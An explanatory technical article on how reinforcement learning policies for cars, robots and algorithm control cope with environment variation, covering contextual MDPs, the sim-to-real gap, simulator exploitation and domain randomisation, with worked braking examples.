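# Robustness of reinforcement learning policies to environment variation in autonomous vehicles, robots and algorithm control

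## Why a trained policy must cope with a changing environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. The agent receives a number that scores what happened, and over many repetitions it shifts towards the actions that bring higher scores. Such agents have beaten human champions at drone racing, and they steer walking robots over rough ground. Most of them learned in a simulator, but they have to work in a world that the simulator only approximates and where conditions change, for example when roads get wet or motors wear out.

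### States, actions and returns

Suppose a car has to stop at a line. At each time step, the environment has a *state*, here the car's speed, its distance to the line and the grip of the road. The agent receives an *observation*, the part of the state that its sensors measure, which may include speed and distance but not grip. It then chooses an *action*, the brake pressure. The environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, for instance a small penalty for harsh braking or a large one for crossing the line. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. The learned rule that maps observations to actions is the *policy*, which is now nearly always a neural network.

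Rewards in research look much like this. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) gives a simulated car 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches and subtracts points for collisions, more at higher speeds. Smaller terms cover red lights, comfort and keeping to the lane.

The standard formal description is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on what came before. If the agent receives only observations, the process is *partially observable*. The agent's aim is a high *return*, the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards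 discounted:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $H$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

The best policy is the one with the highest expected return in this particular process, with its transition function. The objective does not include performance in any other environment. If the simulated road always has the same grip, a policy can rely on exactly that grip without reducing its expected return.

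### Why training happens in simulation

Learning by trial and error takes many attempts. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm for robots, runs the current policy, calculates which actions led to more reward than expected, and makes those actions slightly more likely. It then discards the data and repeats the process with the updated policy. According to *SLAC* (2025), a paper on training robots partly on real hardware, PPO can need billions of samples to converge.

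Collecting training samples on real machines is slow. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), which describes an affordable physical test platform, reports that 10 million training steps take about 19 days when both the camera images and the actuation are real. At that pace, a billion steps would take more than five years. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) estimate that a two-legged robot needs tens of millions of interactions to learn a stable gait. On hardware, that would take months of continuous operation, which would wear down the robot and require a person to be always present to reset it.

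Learning by trial and error can also damage the machine. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, fell about 17,500 times over 16 million steps while learning to walk with PPO. The paper's own method hands control to a separate recovery controller whenever the robot strays too far from an upright pose. This cut the count to about 830, which is still a lot of falls for one robot. The recovery controller also had to be trained, and including the falls from that training shrinks the reduction in a single run from 21-fold to 2.8-fold. For cars, the failures are collisions, and nobody can collect thousands of those on public roads.

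A simulator removes both limits. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, built a driving simulator called Gigaflow and used it to train a policy on 1.6 billion km of driving, or about 9,500 years. Training took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs) and cost less than $5 per million km. Even with a single GPU and eight to ten days per policy, Sisask and colleagues trained on 57 years of driving with one type of network and 630 with another.

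Training times for walking robots have become very short. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid to walk in 15 minutes on one consumer GPU, and they ran policies from the same recipe on real robots. In *XMimic and XSoma*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) reduced the time to under a minute on four larger GPUs, though so far only in simulation.

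Seo and colleagues describe the work as a loop of training in simulation, running the policy on the robot, finding and correcting the simulator's errors, and training again. When a training run lasted days, training took up much of the time. Now that a run takes fifteen minutes, most of the time goes to finding the simulator's errors.

Daneshmand and colleagues note that fine-tuning a policy on the real robot has become common practice. But the initial policy usually comes from a simulator, and it must be good enough from the start not to wreck the robot.

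### The claim that policies must withstand variation

In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) name autonomous vehicles, algorithm control and robotics as promising uses of reinforcement learning. They argue that because reality is "dynamic, open-ended and always changing", algorithms for these uses will need to be robust to variations in their environments and able to transfer and adapt to unseen but similar environments once deployed.

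In autonomous driving, a policy controls steering and acceleration around other road users. In robotics, it moves the joints or rotors of a machine that walks, flies or handles objects. In algorithm control, also called dynamic algorithm configuration, it changes a program's settings, such as an optimiser's step size, while the program runs.

It seems almost obvious that a policy for a car or robot should generalise to similar environments, but this requirement has little content until someone specifies which environments count as similar. Kirk and colleagues point out that one can easily construct families of environments in which no policy could generalise without prior knowledge of the new cases, and that better generalisation in some settings may well mean worse generalisation in others.

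Algorithm control differs from autonomous vehicles and robots because the controlled system is itself software. Developers can usually train the policy on the same algorithm it will later control, and a bad decision mostly wastes computing time. The variation comes from new problem instances rather than from aspects of the physical world that a simulator failed to capture.

### A family of environments: the contextual MDP

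Kirk and colleagues describe the range of environments using the *contextual MDP* from earlier work. It extends an ordinary MDP with a set $C$ of possible contexts and a probability distribution $p(c)$ over them. A *context* $c$ holds the parameters that distinguish one version of the environment from another, such as friction, weather or a problem instance. Fixing $c$ gives an ordinary MDP, written $\mathcal{M}_c$. The context can change the transition function, the reward, the observations and the starting states, but not the set of actions.

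In Kirk and colleagues' driving example, the road surface changes the transitions, the weather and time of day change the observations, the city changes the starting states, and the destination changes the reward.

The expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$ is then

$$J(\pi, c) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi, \mathcal{M}_c}\left[ \sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t \right]$$

and its average over contexts is $\mathbb{E}_{c \sim p}\left[ J(\pi, c) \right]$. The average can hide a good deal, since a policy may do well in nearly all contexts and disastrously in a rare one.

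The agent may or may not observe the context. Gigaflow gives each simulated vehicle the parameters of its own dynamics. Sisask and colleagues sample a friction coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3 for each vehicle but hide it from the policy, which is closer to driving a real car on an unfamiliar road.

The definition keeps the context constant within an episode, but real environments change all the time. A road that turns icy halfway through a drive fits the definition only if the modeller makes friction part of the state or treats the whole pattern of ice along the route as a single context.

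Training contexts are drawn from a distribution $p_{\text{train}}$ and test contexts from a distribution $p_{\text{eval}}$. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) describes the task as learning from contexts drawn from $p_{\text{train}}$, then maximising expected return on $p_{\text{eval}}$ without further adaptation or retraining.

The weakest test of a policy's robustness is to run it in the same environment it was trained in. Much research on Atari games and simulated bodies tested policies this way, and many of those policies failed when the environment changed slightly.

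A stricter test is to run the policy on new environments drawn from the same distribution as the training ones. Procgen, for example, is a suite of video games that generates each level from a random seed. Policies are normally trained on 200 levels and tested on the full range, so a good test score means the policy has not just memorised the training levels.

The hardest test of a policy is a change in the distribution of environments. Moving from a simulator to the real world always changes it, and moving between two simulations can too. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained driving policies by *self-play*, in which a policy trains among copies of itself. With a simple reward, the policy caused almost no collisions in traffic made up of its copies. It did worse in traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule-based model of how cars follow one another, and training for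 up to 100 billion steps did not eliminate the difference.

How far a new environment lies from the training conditions also matters. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) requires that no test context appear in training but lets the test and training ranges overlap, and calls the case where every test value lies within the training limits *interpolation*. For a car trained on friction between 0.7 and 1.3, a new value of 1.0 is interpolation. Ice, at around 0.1, is *extrapolation*, and success at one is weak evidence about the other.

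Researchers often report the *generalisation gap*, the average return on training contexts minus the average on test contexts. Kirk and colleagues recommend it only as a supplement to the test score, because a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero.

### Robustness, zero-shot generalisation and adaptation

People confuse robustness, zero-shot generalisation and adaptation, partly because a single policy can show all three. *Robustness* means that a fixed policy keeps working as the context varies over some stated set. A car that always brakes early and gently is robust to a range of road surfaces, whether or not it was trained on them. *Zero-shot generalisation* means that a policy performs well in environments it has not encountered before, without further training in them. *Adaptation* means that a policy adjusts its behaviour to the conditions it meets during use. An adaptive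 car might detect its wheels slipping when it first brakes and leave more room for the rest of the stop.

The overlap between the last two causes most of the confusion. A policy with memory, such as a recurrent network, can infer the type of road from the first seconds of an episode and adjust its behaviour while its learned weights stay frozen. Kirk and colleagues count this as zero-shot because the policy is not trained further. A policy that keeps updating its weights after deployment also adapts, but it falls outside the zero-shot setting. Bao and colleagues instead distinguish robustness training in the simulator from adaptation after deployment.

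Kirk and colleagues argue that in high-stakes uses someone will have to verify or audit the policy, probably at some expense, and repeat the work after each weight update. This favours a policy with fixed weights. Continued learning can still be useful, but even a policy that will go on learning has to be reasonably good when it is deployed, or deploying it would not be safe.

### The reality gap and the performance gap

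Simulator and reality are two contexts of special interest, and they can differ in two senses that are easy to run together. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, call the difference between the environments themselves the *reality gap*. It has two main parts, one for dynamics and one for perception:

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{M}_r}\left[ D\big( T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\|\, T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a) \big) \right]$$

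$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{S}_r}\left[ D\big( O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s) \big) \right]$$

The formula takes states and actions from the real system $\mathcal{M}_r$ and averages the disagreement $D$ between what happens next in the simulator and what happens next in reality. It does the same for sensor readings, where $O$ is the sensor model and $\mathcal{S}_r$ denotes the real states.

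The *performance gap* is the difference in return for one given policy:

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \left| J(\pi, c_{\text{sim}}) - J(\pi, c_{\text{real}}) \right|$$

The same simulator error can cause a large performance gap for one policy and none for another, as the braking car shows. Suppose the car approaches the line at 15 m/s, and the road has a friction coefficient of 0.8 in the simulator but 0.6 in reality. Full braking then takes about 14.3 m in the simulator and 19.1 m in reality. A policy that brakes fully from 14.5 m before the line stops just in time in simulation but overshoots the real line by more than 4 m. Another policy starts braking 25 m before the line and slows at a steady 4.5 m/s². It stops at the line in both cases, so its performance gap is zero. The friction error doesn't affect this policy because it never needs more friction than the real road provides.

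Feedback can achieve the same result. If the real brakes deliver 10% less force than the simulated ones, the car slows too little, and a policy that receives continual speed measurements responds by braking harder.

Aljalbout and colleagues hold that an exact copy of reality is neither achievable nor necessary. In work they review, models that were accurate mainly where returns are high gave better control than uniformly accurate models. In another study, which tuned a controller on simulated physical parameters, the most likely estimate of the true parameters did not give the best control. Results from walking robots also support this view. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *Physical AI* (2026), reports that walking policies trained entirely in simulation, with randomised dynamics, now routinely transfer to real robots without fine-tuning. Transfer is harder for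 tasks that involve handling objects, and typically still requires some real data.

A small physical error can also cause a large loss. Training makes this more likely than chance would, because maximising return can produce a policy that exploits the simulator's errors. If the reward had favoured reaching the line quickly, training would have pushed the policy towards the late, hard braking that fails on the real road.

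Minimising the performance gap between simulation and the real world, which Aljalbout and colleagues state as the overall goal, is not enough on its own. A car that never leaves its parking space has a negligible gap, so anyone who reports the gap also needs to report the real-world return.

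## Where environments vary and how variation breaks a policy

A policy's commands move the machine, and the movement changes what the sensors measure next. Real conditions can differ from training conditions at any point in this loop.

### The braking car in numbers

Suppose a lorry is standing at the line where the car has to stop, so that overshooting means a collision. On a level road, a car that brakes as hard as its tyres allow stops within

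$$d = \frac{v^2}{2 \mu g}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\mu$ is the friction coefficient between tyres and road, and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². At 15 m/s (54 km/h), this gives 14.3 m on a dry road with friction 0.8, but 38.2 m on a slippery road with friction 0.3, roughly that of packed snow.

Suppose a policy trained only on the dry road has learned the late, hard braking described earlier. It starts braking fully 15 m before the lorry and, on the dry road, stops with 0.7 m to spare. On the slippery road, it hits the lorry at 11.7 m/s.

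A delay can cause a collision even on the dry road. If 0.3 s pass between the measurement and braking, the car travels another 4.5 m at full speed. This increases its total stopping distance to 18.8 m, and it hits the lorry at 7.8 m/s.

### Where shifts enter the loop

Friction, mass and stiffness affect a system's *dynamics*, the way it moves in response to forces. When the simulated dynamics are wrong, a robot typically overshoots, lags behind its commands or slips, but the symptoms can also be stranger. *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-legged robot trained without simulated static friction, the resistance a joint must overcome before it starts to move. The real robot could walk backwards but fell when it walked forwards. It walked well only after the researchers included static friction in training.

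Contact is especially hard to simulate. Some physics engines treat touching bodies as slightly soft, which keeps the calculation stable. *Physical AI* warns that a simulated part may then slide into a tight hole where the real part would jam.

A motor's maximum torque also depends on the battery voltage, which drops under heavy load and as the battery ages. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators rarely model this, so fast movements can fall short on the real machine. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that the legs of Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot swung forward more slowly than in simulation, which they attribute to power limits missing from their model.

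Simulated observations can differ from real ones even when the simulator's physics is right. Cameras blur and distort fast motion, and depth sensors lose data on shiny surfaces. The policy then typically makes a sensible movement in the wrong place or at the wrong time. Many simulators add independent random noise to each reading, but real sensor errors often persist from one reading to the next. A policy can average out independent noise over a few readings, but averaging can't correct a speedometer that reads 10% too low for the whole drive.

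Actuators, such as motors and brakes, and their control electronics turn the policy's commands into movement. Gears have play in them, and manufacturers build in filters and current limits that outsiders often cannot inspect. These can make the movement jerky or unstable. The legged robot in *SLIM* (2025), which carries an arm on its back, sometimes shook violently when it stopped walking, but rarely did so in simulation. The paper lists play in the gears and torque limits among the effects it did not model, but it does not attribute the shaking to them. Hiding the arm's commands and position from the walking policy removed most of the shaking.

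Actuators also *saturate*, meaning that beyond some limit a stronger command has no further effect. An electric motor delivers less torque at high speed because its own rotation generates a voltage that opposes the supply. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that a policy trained without this limit learned a gait that required more torque than the motors could deliver. Under realistic limits, the robot ran short of power and its body pitched back and forth near top speed.

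Timing errors do more harm the faster a system moves. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) ran a robot arm smoothly with a total delay of about 40 ms, including 5 ms for the policy's computation. When they raised the computation time to 60 ms, the arm jittered and performed much worse.

Delay harms a policy because the observation is out of date by the time the robot acts on it, and because the robot may stand still while the network computes. *VLALagBench* (2026) separates these two effects for vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. In one task, with a target moving at 0.1 m/s and a delay of 200 ms, letting the robot keep moving during the computation raised one model's success rate from 48.5% to 81.5%.

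A shift can also change what a scene means while the physics and the image stay almost the same. Suppose roadworks have added a temporary stop line several metres before the painted one. A car trained only with painted lines may brake perfectly but stop at the wrong line. The symptom is a well-executed action that is wrong for the situation. The car needs training examples in which it must stop at the temporary line, and more accurate simulated physics would not help.

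A policy can also fail when other agents behave differently than they did in training. Aljalbout and colleagues observe that simulators usually represent people as simple agents with preset movements and basic reactions, which a policy can exploit. If simulated drivers always brake for a car that pulls out, the policy earns reward for pulling out into small gaps, but a real driver may be looking the other way and not brake. People also react to what the policy does, so recordings of their behavior around human drivers may not show how they would behave around the policy. The self-play policies in the previous section, which did worse in rule-based traffic than among their own copies, had a milder version of this problem.

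### Success that exists only in the simulator

A simulator can model the physics accurately and still score the task incorrectly. *Physical AI* gives the example of a simulated assembly task that counts an insertion as successful once the part reaches the right depth, even if the part would not hold in a real fixture. Simulated rewards may also use information that the real robot's sensors don't provide, such as exact contact points, so developers cannot compute the same score on the real machine to check it.

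Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, compared nine simulators by the policies trained in them. Two simulators whose policies stood still ranked third and fourth by total reward, because a robot that stands still never falls. Singh then introduced a score for following the commanded speed and direction, on which standing still earns 0.069 and a working policy earns 0.942.

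### How a policy comes to exploit simulator errors

Every simulator gives some behaviours more reward than they would earn in deployment and others less. During training, the policy tries many behaviours more or less at random. The algorithm makes the over-rewarded ones more likely, so the policy tries more behaviours like them and drops the under-rewarded ones. Training therefore favours the simulator errors that inflate reward, instead of averaging over all the errors.

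A robotic fish at ETH Zurich shows this in detail. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, used a fast water model that calculates thrust from the tail's speed at each instant and ignores the wake. For a tail that swings with amplitude $A$ and frequency $f$,

$$v = 2\pi f A, \qquad F_{\text{thrust}} \propto v^2$$

The model calculates thrust from speed, so a 30° swing once per second and a 5° flutter six times per second produce the same simulated thrust. A real fish gets its thrust from large strokes that shed vortices, which the model cannot represent. A policy with direct control of the motor converged on the flutter. Capping the motor's speed did not help, because the policy reached the same speed with smaller, more frequent strokes.

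The researchers had fitted the water model to tail movements between 1 and 4 Hz. Only 44% of the unconstrained policy's tail movement, measured by the power in its velocity, fell below 4 Hz. They never ran this policy on the real fish, so nobody knows whether the flutter would have failed. But they could show that the policy had moved to a frequency range where no measurement supported the simulator.

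Singh's audit tested neural-network simulators that had learned to predict a four-legged robot's movements from 10,000 recorded steps of walking. The robot never fell in the recording, so the networks had no examples of falls to learn from. A second, physics-based simulator stood in for a real robot. In several of the learned simulators, policies fell in at most 0.2% of the 512 simulated episodes, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes in the physics simulator.

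Some exploits are physically possible but depend on precision that the real machine lacks. Some of Yin and colleagues' policies learned to turn a peg the right way round by dropping it above the hole and catching it. This worked in simulation but was prone to fail on the real arm because it needs exact timing. Other training runs that differed only in their random seed produced more robust methods. To choose among the policies, the researchers added noise to each one's actions and kept the one that still succeeded most often.

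*Physical AI* also suggests replaying successful episodes with a smaller time step or slightly different contact settings and discarding behaviours that stop working. The smaller time step exposes tricks that rely on numerical errors, but it would miss the fish's flutter because a finer calculation of the same water model gives the same thrust.

### How small errors grow

A policy's errors carry over because each action changes the next input, whereas a wrong label in image recognition has no effect on the next image. If a car steers slightly too far left, the next camera image shows the road from an unusual angle. If the policy had little training on images from that angle, its next steering command is likely to be worse, and the car drifts further.

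A theorem about imitation learning, where a policy copies an expert, bounds how much errors can compound. Suppose the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step in the situations the expert meets, and loses at most one point per bad step. If errors did not carry over, the expected loss over $T$ steps would be at most $T\epsilon$. But one early error can take the policy into situations the expert never met and spoil all the remaining steps, so the worst-case loss grows in proportion to $T^2\epsilon$. With 100 steps and one error per thousand, the worst-case loss rises from 0.1 points to something on the order of 10. *Physical AI* adds that the growth can be linear if training covers the situations that follow mistakes and the expert can recover from them with little loss. The theorem does not cover reinforcement learning, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning can also end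 up in situations it has never practised.

Feedback can stop errors from growing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tensegrity Robot Locomotion* (2016) tested this on SUPERball, a rolling robot made of rods and cables. Replaying a fixed sequence of commands that had worked in simulation produced no sensible movement, because friction in the real cables kept the motors from reaching their positions on time. The policy that received accelerometer readings rolled the same robot without retuning.

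Simulators that take their own predictions as input become less accurate over long runs. Singh compared networks trained to predict one step ahead with networks trained on longer runs of their own predictions. The one-step networks were more accurate for a single step, but after 100 steps (two seconds), their error was 2.6 times that of the other networks. A policy trained on long simulated runs also learns from the later, less accurate predictions.

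### When the right action depends on something hidden

Feedback comes too late to help the car on the slippery road. Until the car brakes, its speed and distance readings are the same on both roads, so a policy that receives only these readings has to start braking at the same point on both. The first sign of poor grip comes when the car brakes at 15 m, but by then it needs 38.2 m to stop. Braking harder would not help because the tyres are already at the limit of their grip.

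A policy can avoid a collision on both roads by starting to brake 39 m before the lorry and slowing at a steady 2.9 m/s², which even the slippery road allows. On a dry road, this takes about 1.7 s longer than late, hard braking. If the reward subtracts one point per second and 100 points per collision, hard braking has the higher average return as long as fewer than about 1.7% of the training roads are slippery. A policy that collides on every slippery road can therefore be optimal for that training distribution. Preventing these collisions requires a different objective or a way to detect the grip earlier, because better optimisation would still favour hard braking.

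### Shifts that combine and conditions that drift

Tests that change one condition at a time can miss dangerous combinations. Suppose the policy commands full braking when the car is 20 m from the lorry. The car needs 19.1 m to stop with friction of 0.6, and 18.8 m with a 0.3 s delay on a dry road, so it passes both tests. With the lower friction and the delay together, it needs 23.6 m and hits the lorry. Some shifts also amplify each other. A speedometer that reads 15 m/s when the car is travelling at 16.5 m/s adds 3 m to the stopping distance at friction 0.8, but 8 m at friction 0.3.

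A learned policy can fail on a new combination of conditions even when it has trained on each condition separately. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested a robot on a task with a microwave oven. A baseline policy had trained with a normal load in one visual setting and an extra 500 g in another. The policy failed all ten trials with the normal load in the second setting. After training that included this pairing, it succeeded in all ten. A plausible explanation is that the baseline policy had used the background to guess the load.

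Conditions also change during use, at different speeds. An object's mass usually stays the same throughout an episode, sensor noise changes with every reading, and a motor's response drifts slowly as it heats up and wears. Slow drift is easy to miss if only successes and failures are logged. The car that stops with 0.7 m to spare can lose only about 4.5% of its braking force and still stop in time. As its brakes wear, it might stop a little closer to the lorry each day for months before hitting it. Logging the remaining distance would reveal the decline before the collision.

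### Why a more accurate simulator is not enough

Better models help. After Miller and colleagues fitted joint friction and motor limits to measurements from the real Spot, its top speed rose from under 4 m/s to 5.2 m/s. Tao and colleagues' robot reached 12.4 m/s in simulation and 11.65 m/s outdoors, a loss of 6%. The earlier robots in their comparison lost 9% to 39%, though these figures come from separate papers on different machines.

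Some of the remaining error is out of reach. In chaotic systems such as turbulent air, a small error $\delta_0$ in the starting state grows roughly as $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the growth rate. The time until it reaches a given size $\Delta$ is

$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely adds only $2.3/\lambda$ to this time, however good the measurements already are. A simulator can still reproduce typical gusts, but it can't predict the particular gust that will hit a drone tomorrow.

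Robots wear with use, so a simulator fitted to a robot today will describe it less accurately after a year. The simulator may never have been accurate for other robots of the same model. People are even harder to simulate, since no known equations predict what a given driver will do.

A simulator calibrated to match the recordings can still have the wrong parameters, because different combinations of motor strength, load and controller settings can produce almost the same movement. Adjusting parameters also cannot add a mechanism that the simulator lacks. *Physical AI* describes a robot whose pulls on an office drawer keep stalling, while the simulated drawer opens easily. The real drawer has a soft-close damper and a catch that are missing from the simulation, and engineers have to discover these before they can model them.

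A simulator can even become more accurate in the wrong way and produce worse policies. Singh took a learned simulator that produced walking policies and trained it further on data from the physics simulator used for testing. All 18 resulting versions predicted that physics better one and eight steps ahead, but 13 no longer produced policies that walked. Singh measured the prediction errors on recordings of a competent walker, whereas a policy in training spends much of its time stumbling.

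Crude simulators can also be good enough. *Unlocking the Potential of Simulators* (2017) reports that a simple simulator designed for reinforcement learning produced a better policy for a real robot pivoting an object than high-fidelity simulators did. Maloney and colleagues kept their crude water model and instead restricted the policy, which could choose the size and rhythm of the tail strokes only up to a maximum frequency. In training, that maximum matched the range they had measured. The simulated motor was also far stiffer and quicker than the real one. Even so, the real robot fish came within 20 cm of its target in 20 of 30 runs in an outdoor pool.

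## Training on many environments and against the worst one

To train a car not to hit a lorry on slippery roads, even when such roads are rare in training, developers can change the training environments or how the objective combines the returns from them.

### Average, worst case and the ground between

Developers usually maximise either the average return over a distribution $p$ of contexts or the lowest return over an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, the set of contexts that the policy has to withstand:

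$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p}\left[ J(\pi, c) \right] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_\pi \; \min_{c \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi, c)$$

The average requires a probability for every context. The worst case only requires a decision about which contexts to include.

Suppose friction is low on 5% of days. Braking late has no penalty on a dry day, but on a slippery day it causes a collision, which has a penalty of 100. Always braking early prevents collisions but has a penalty of 10 every day for lost time.

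| | Dry day | Slippery day | Average | Worst 20% of days | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late braking | 0 | 100 | 5 | 25 | 100 |
| Early braking | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Late braking does better on average, but early braking does better in the worst case. If slippery days have probability $p$, late braking loses $100p$ points on average, so early braking becomes the better average-case choice once $p$ exceeds 10%. This threshold is roughly the points lost to caution divided by the points lost in a collision. In the previous section, caution lost only about 1.7 points, so the switch came at 1.7%. The worst-case choice is early braking even if only one day in a million is slippery.

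*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average result over the worst $\alpha$ share of cases. Setting $\alpha = 100\%$ gives the ordinary average, and a very small $\alpha$ gives the worst case. For late braking, the worst 20% of days are the 5% that are slippery and 15% that are dry, and their average cost is 25. Early braking has the lower CVaR at every level below 50%.

CVaR is also the worst case against an opponent who can make any context up to $1/\alpha$ times as frequent as it really is. At $\alpha = 20\%$, the opponent can raise the share of slippery days from 5% to 25%, and late braking again has an expected loss of 25. This is milder than a full worst case, in which every day would be slippery.

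If the uncertainty set contains a sheet of ice on which every policy crashes, all policies have the same worst case and the plain worst-case objective cannot distinguish between them. One remedy is to minimise the largest *regret*, a policy's shortfall from the best policy for each context. Late braking has a regret of 90 on slippery days, early braking has a regret of 10 on dry days, and both have zero regret on the ice, so this objective favours early braking. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses regret for its worst-case controller because it simplifies the analysis.

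### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation is the usual way to train for the average. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, describe it as a small change to ordinary training:

1. Draw simulator parameters, such as friction, mass and sensor noise, from chosen ranges.
2. Run the current policy for one episode in a simulator with these parameters.
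3. Do the same in many other simulators, usually in parallel.
4. Update the policy with a standard algorithm such as PPO, then draw new parameters.

The policy normally doesn't receive the environment's parameters, so it has to choose actions that work across their range or infer the parameters from what it observes.

Training on many environments is older than deep learning. The 2021 review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* describes work from 1995 that added random noise to a robot's sensors and actuators during learning and arguably achieved the first transfer from simulation to a real robot. Newer methods vary the simulator's physical parameters directly.

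Choosing the ranges is the hard part. Engineers typically calibrate the simulator to the real system, then pick a reasonable-looking range around each calibrated value. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, showed that this choice strongly affects real-world performance. The real system may lie outside ranges that are too narrow, while ranges that are too wide make the policy overly cautious. For example, a car that cannot sense grip and trains on friction down to 0.05 would have to start braking 229 m before the lorry to be safe on every training road.

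Recordings from the real system can replace some of the guesswork. In offline domain randomisation, developers look for the distribution $p_\phi$ over simulator parameters $\xi$ that makes the recorded transitions most likely:

$$\max_\phi \sum_{(s,a,s')} \log \, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p_\phi}\left[ T_\xi(s' \mid s,a) \right]$$

They then train the policy on simulators drawn from the fitted distribution. Fickinger and colleagues proved that with enough data this distribution converges to the true parameters, provided that the simulator can represent the real system and the recordings are informative enough to identify its parameters. In the limit, the distribution shrinks to a point and the method becomes system identification. That suits a single robot in a laboratory, but developers of a car would want to keep a range of parameters because the road changes from day to day.

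### Automatic domain randomisation and the Rubik's cube

Automatic domain randomisation widens the parameter ranges as the policy improves. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI developed it in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Training starts in one environment, calibrated to the real robot, so each parameter's lower and upper limits start out equal. In some episodes, the algorithm sets one randomly chosen parameter to one of its limits and draws the others from their current ranges. Once it has enough results for that limit, it averages them, then moves the limit outwards by a fixed step if the policy succeeds often enough, or back in if the policy does badly.

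The researchers used this method to train a five-fingered robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Existing software worked out which faces to turn, and the policy only had to move the fingers. The training varied

- the simulator's physics, including friction, gravity and the size of the cube
- delays and play in the motors
- noise in the observations, with some errors redrawn at every step and others lasting a whole episode
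- lighting, camera positions, colours and textures, for the separate network that located the cube in camera images.

Small neural networks with random weights also generated disturbances to represent unmodelled physical effects. The policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months.

On the real hand, the best policy completed half of a standard scramble (15 face rotations) in six of ten trials and the full scramble in two of ten. The full scramble needed 26 quarter turns, the most that any position of the cube can require. In these trials, sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces. When the cameras also had to supply the angles, the policy completed the half scramble twice and never completed the full one.

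A policy trained for two weeks with hand-picked ranges completed neither scramble, but it had far less training than the best policy. A policy trained for the same time with automatic randomisation also completed neither, though it averaged 3.8 successful moves per trial, compared with 1.8 for the hand-picked ranges.

An easier task, turning a plain block to a series of target orientations, gives better evidence for the method. After equal training, the policy trained with automatic ranges averaged 13.3 successes in a row on the real hand, compared with 2.7 for the policy trained with hand-picked ranges. In simulation they had scored 40.5 and 42.5, which did not predict the difference on the real hand. The simulated test used hand-picked ranges, which favoured the policy trained on them.

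The benefit of randomisation is even clearer in the vision network. Randomisation reduced the network's error in estimating the cube's orientation from about 129° to 7.8° on real images, while increasing it from about 4° to 6.5° in simulation.

Akkaya and colleagues also found signs that the policy adapted during use. Its weights were fixed after training, but it was a recurrent network and so had a memory. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at about 4 seconds. When the researchers erased the memory partway through, the next flip was slower, and then the times fell again. Suddenly changing the physics had a similar effect and also caused more failures. When they disabled a joint, failures jumped and then gradually declined, though the policy never fully recovered.

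A simple classifier could also predict properties of the environment from the policy's memory, although nothing in the training had rewarded the policy for storing them. At the start of an episode the classifier did little better than guessing, but later it could tell whether the cube was larger or smaller than average more than 80% of the time. For the cube's mass its accuracy reached only 50–60%, possibly because mass matters less for turning the faces.

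The evidence of adaptation on the real hand is more anecdotal. The policy still turned faces when the hand wore a rubber glove, had some of its fingers tied together or was prodded with a toy giraffe, but the researchers didn't measure how often. In the same project, an older block-turning policy that had averaged 18.8 successes in its original test averaged 4.0 when run unchanged on the updated hand.

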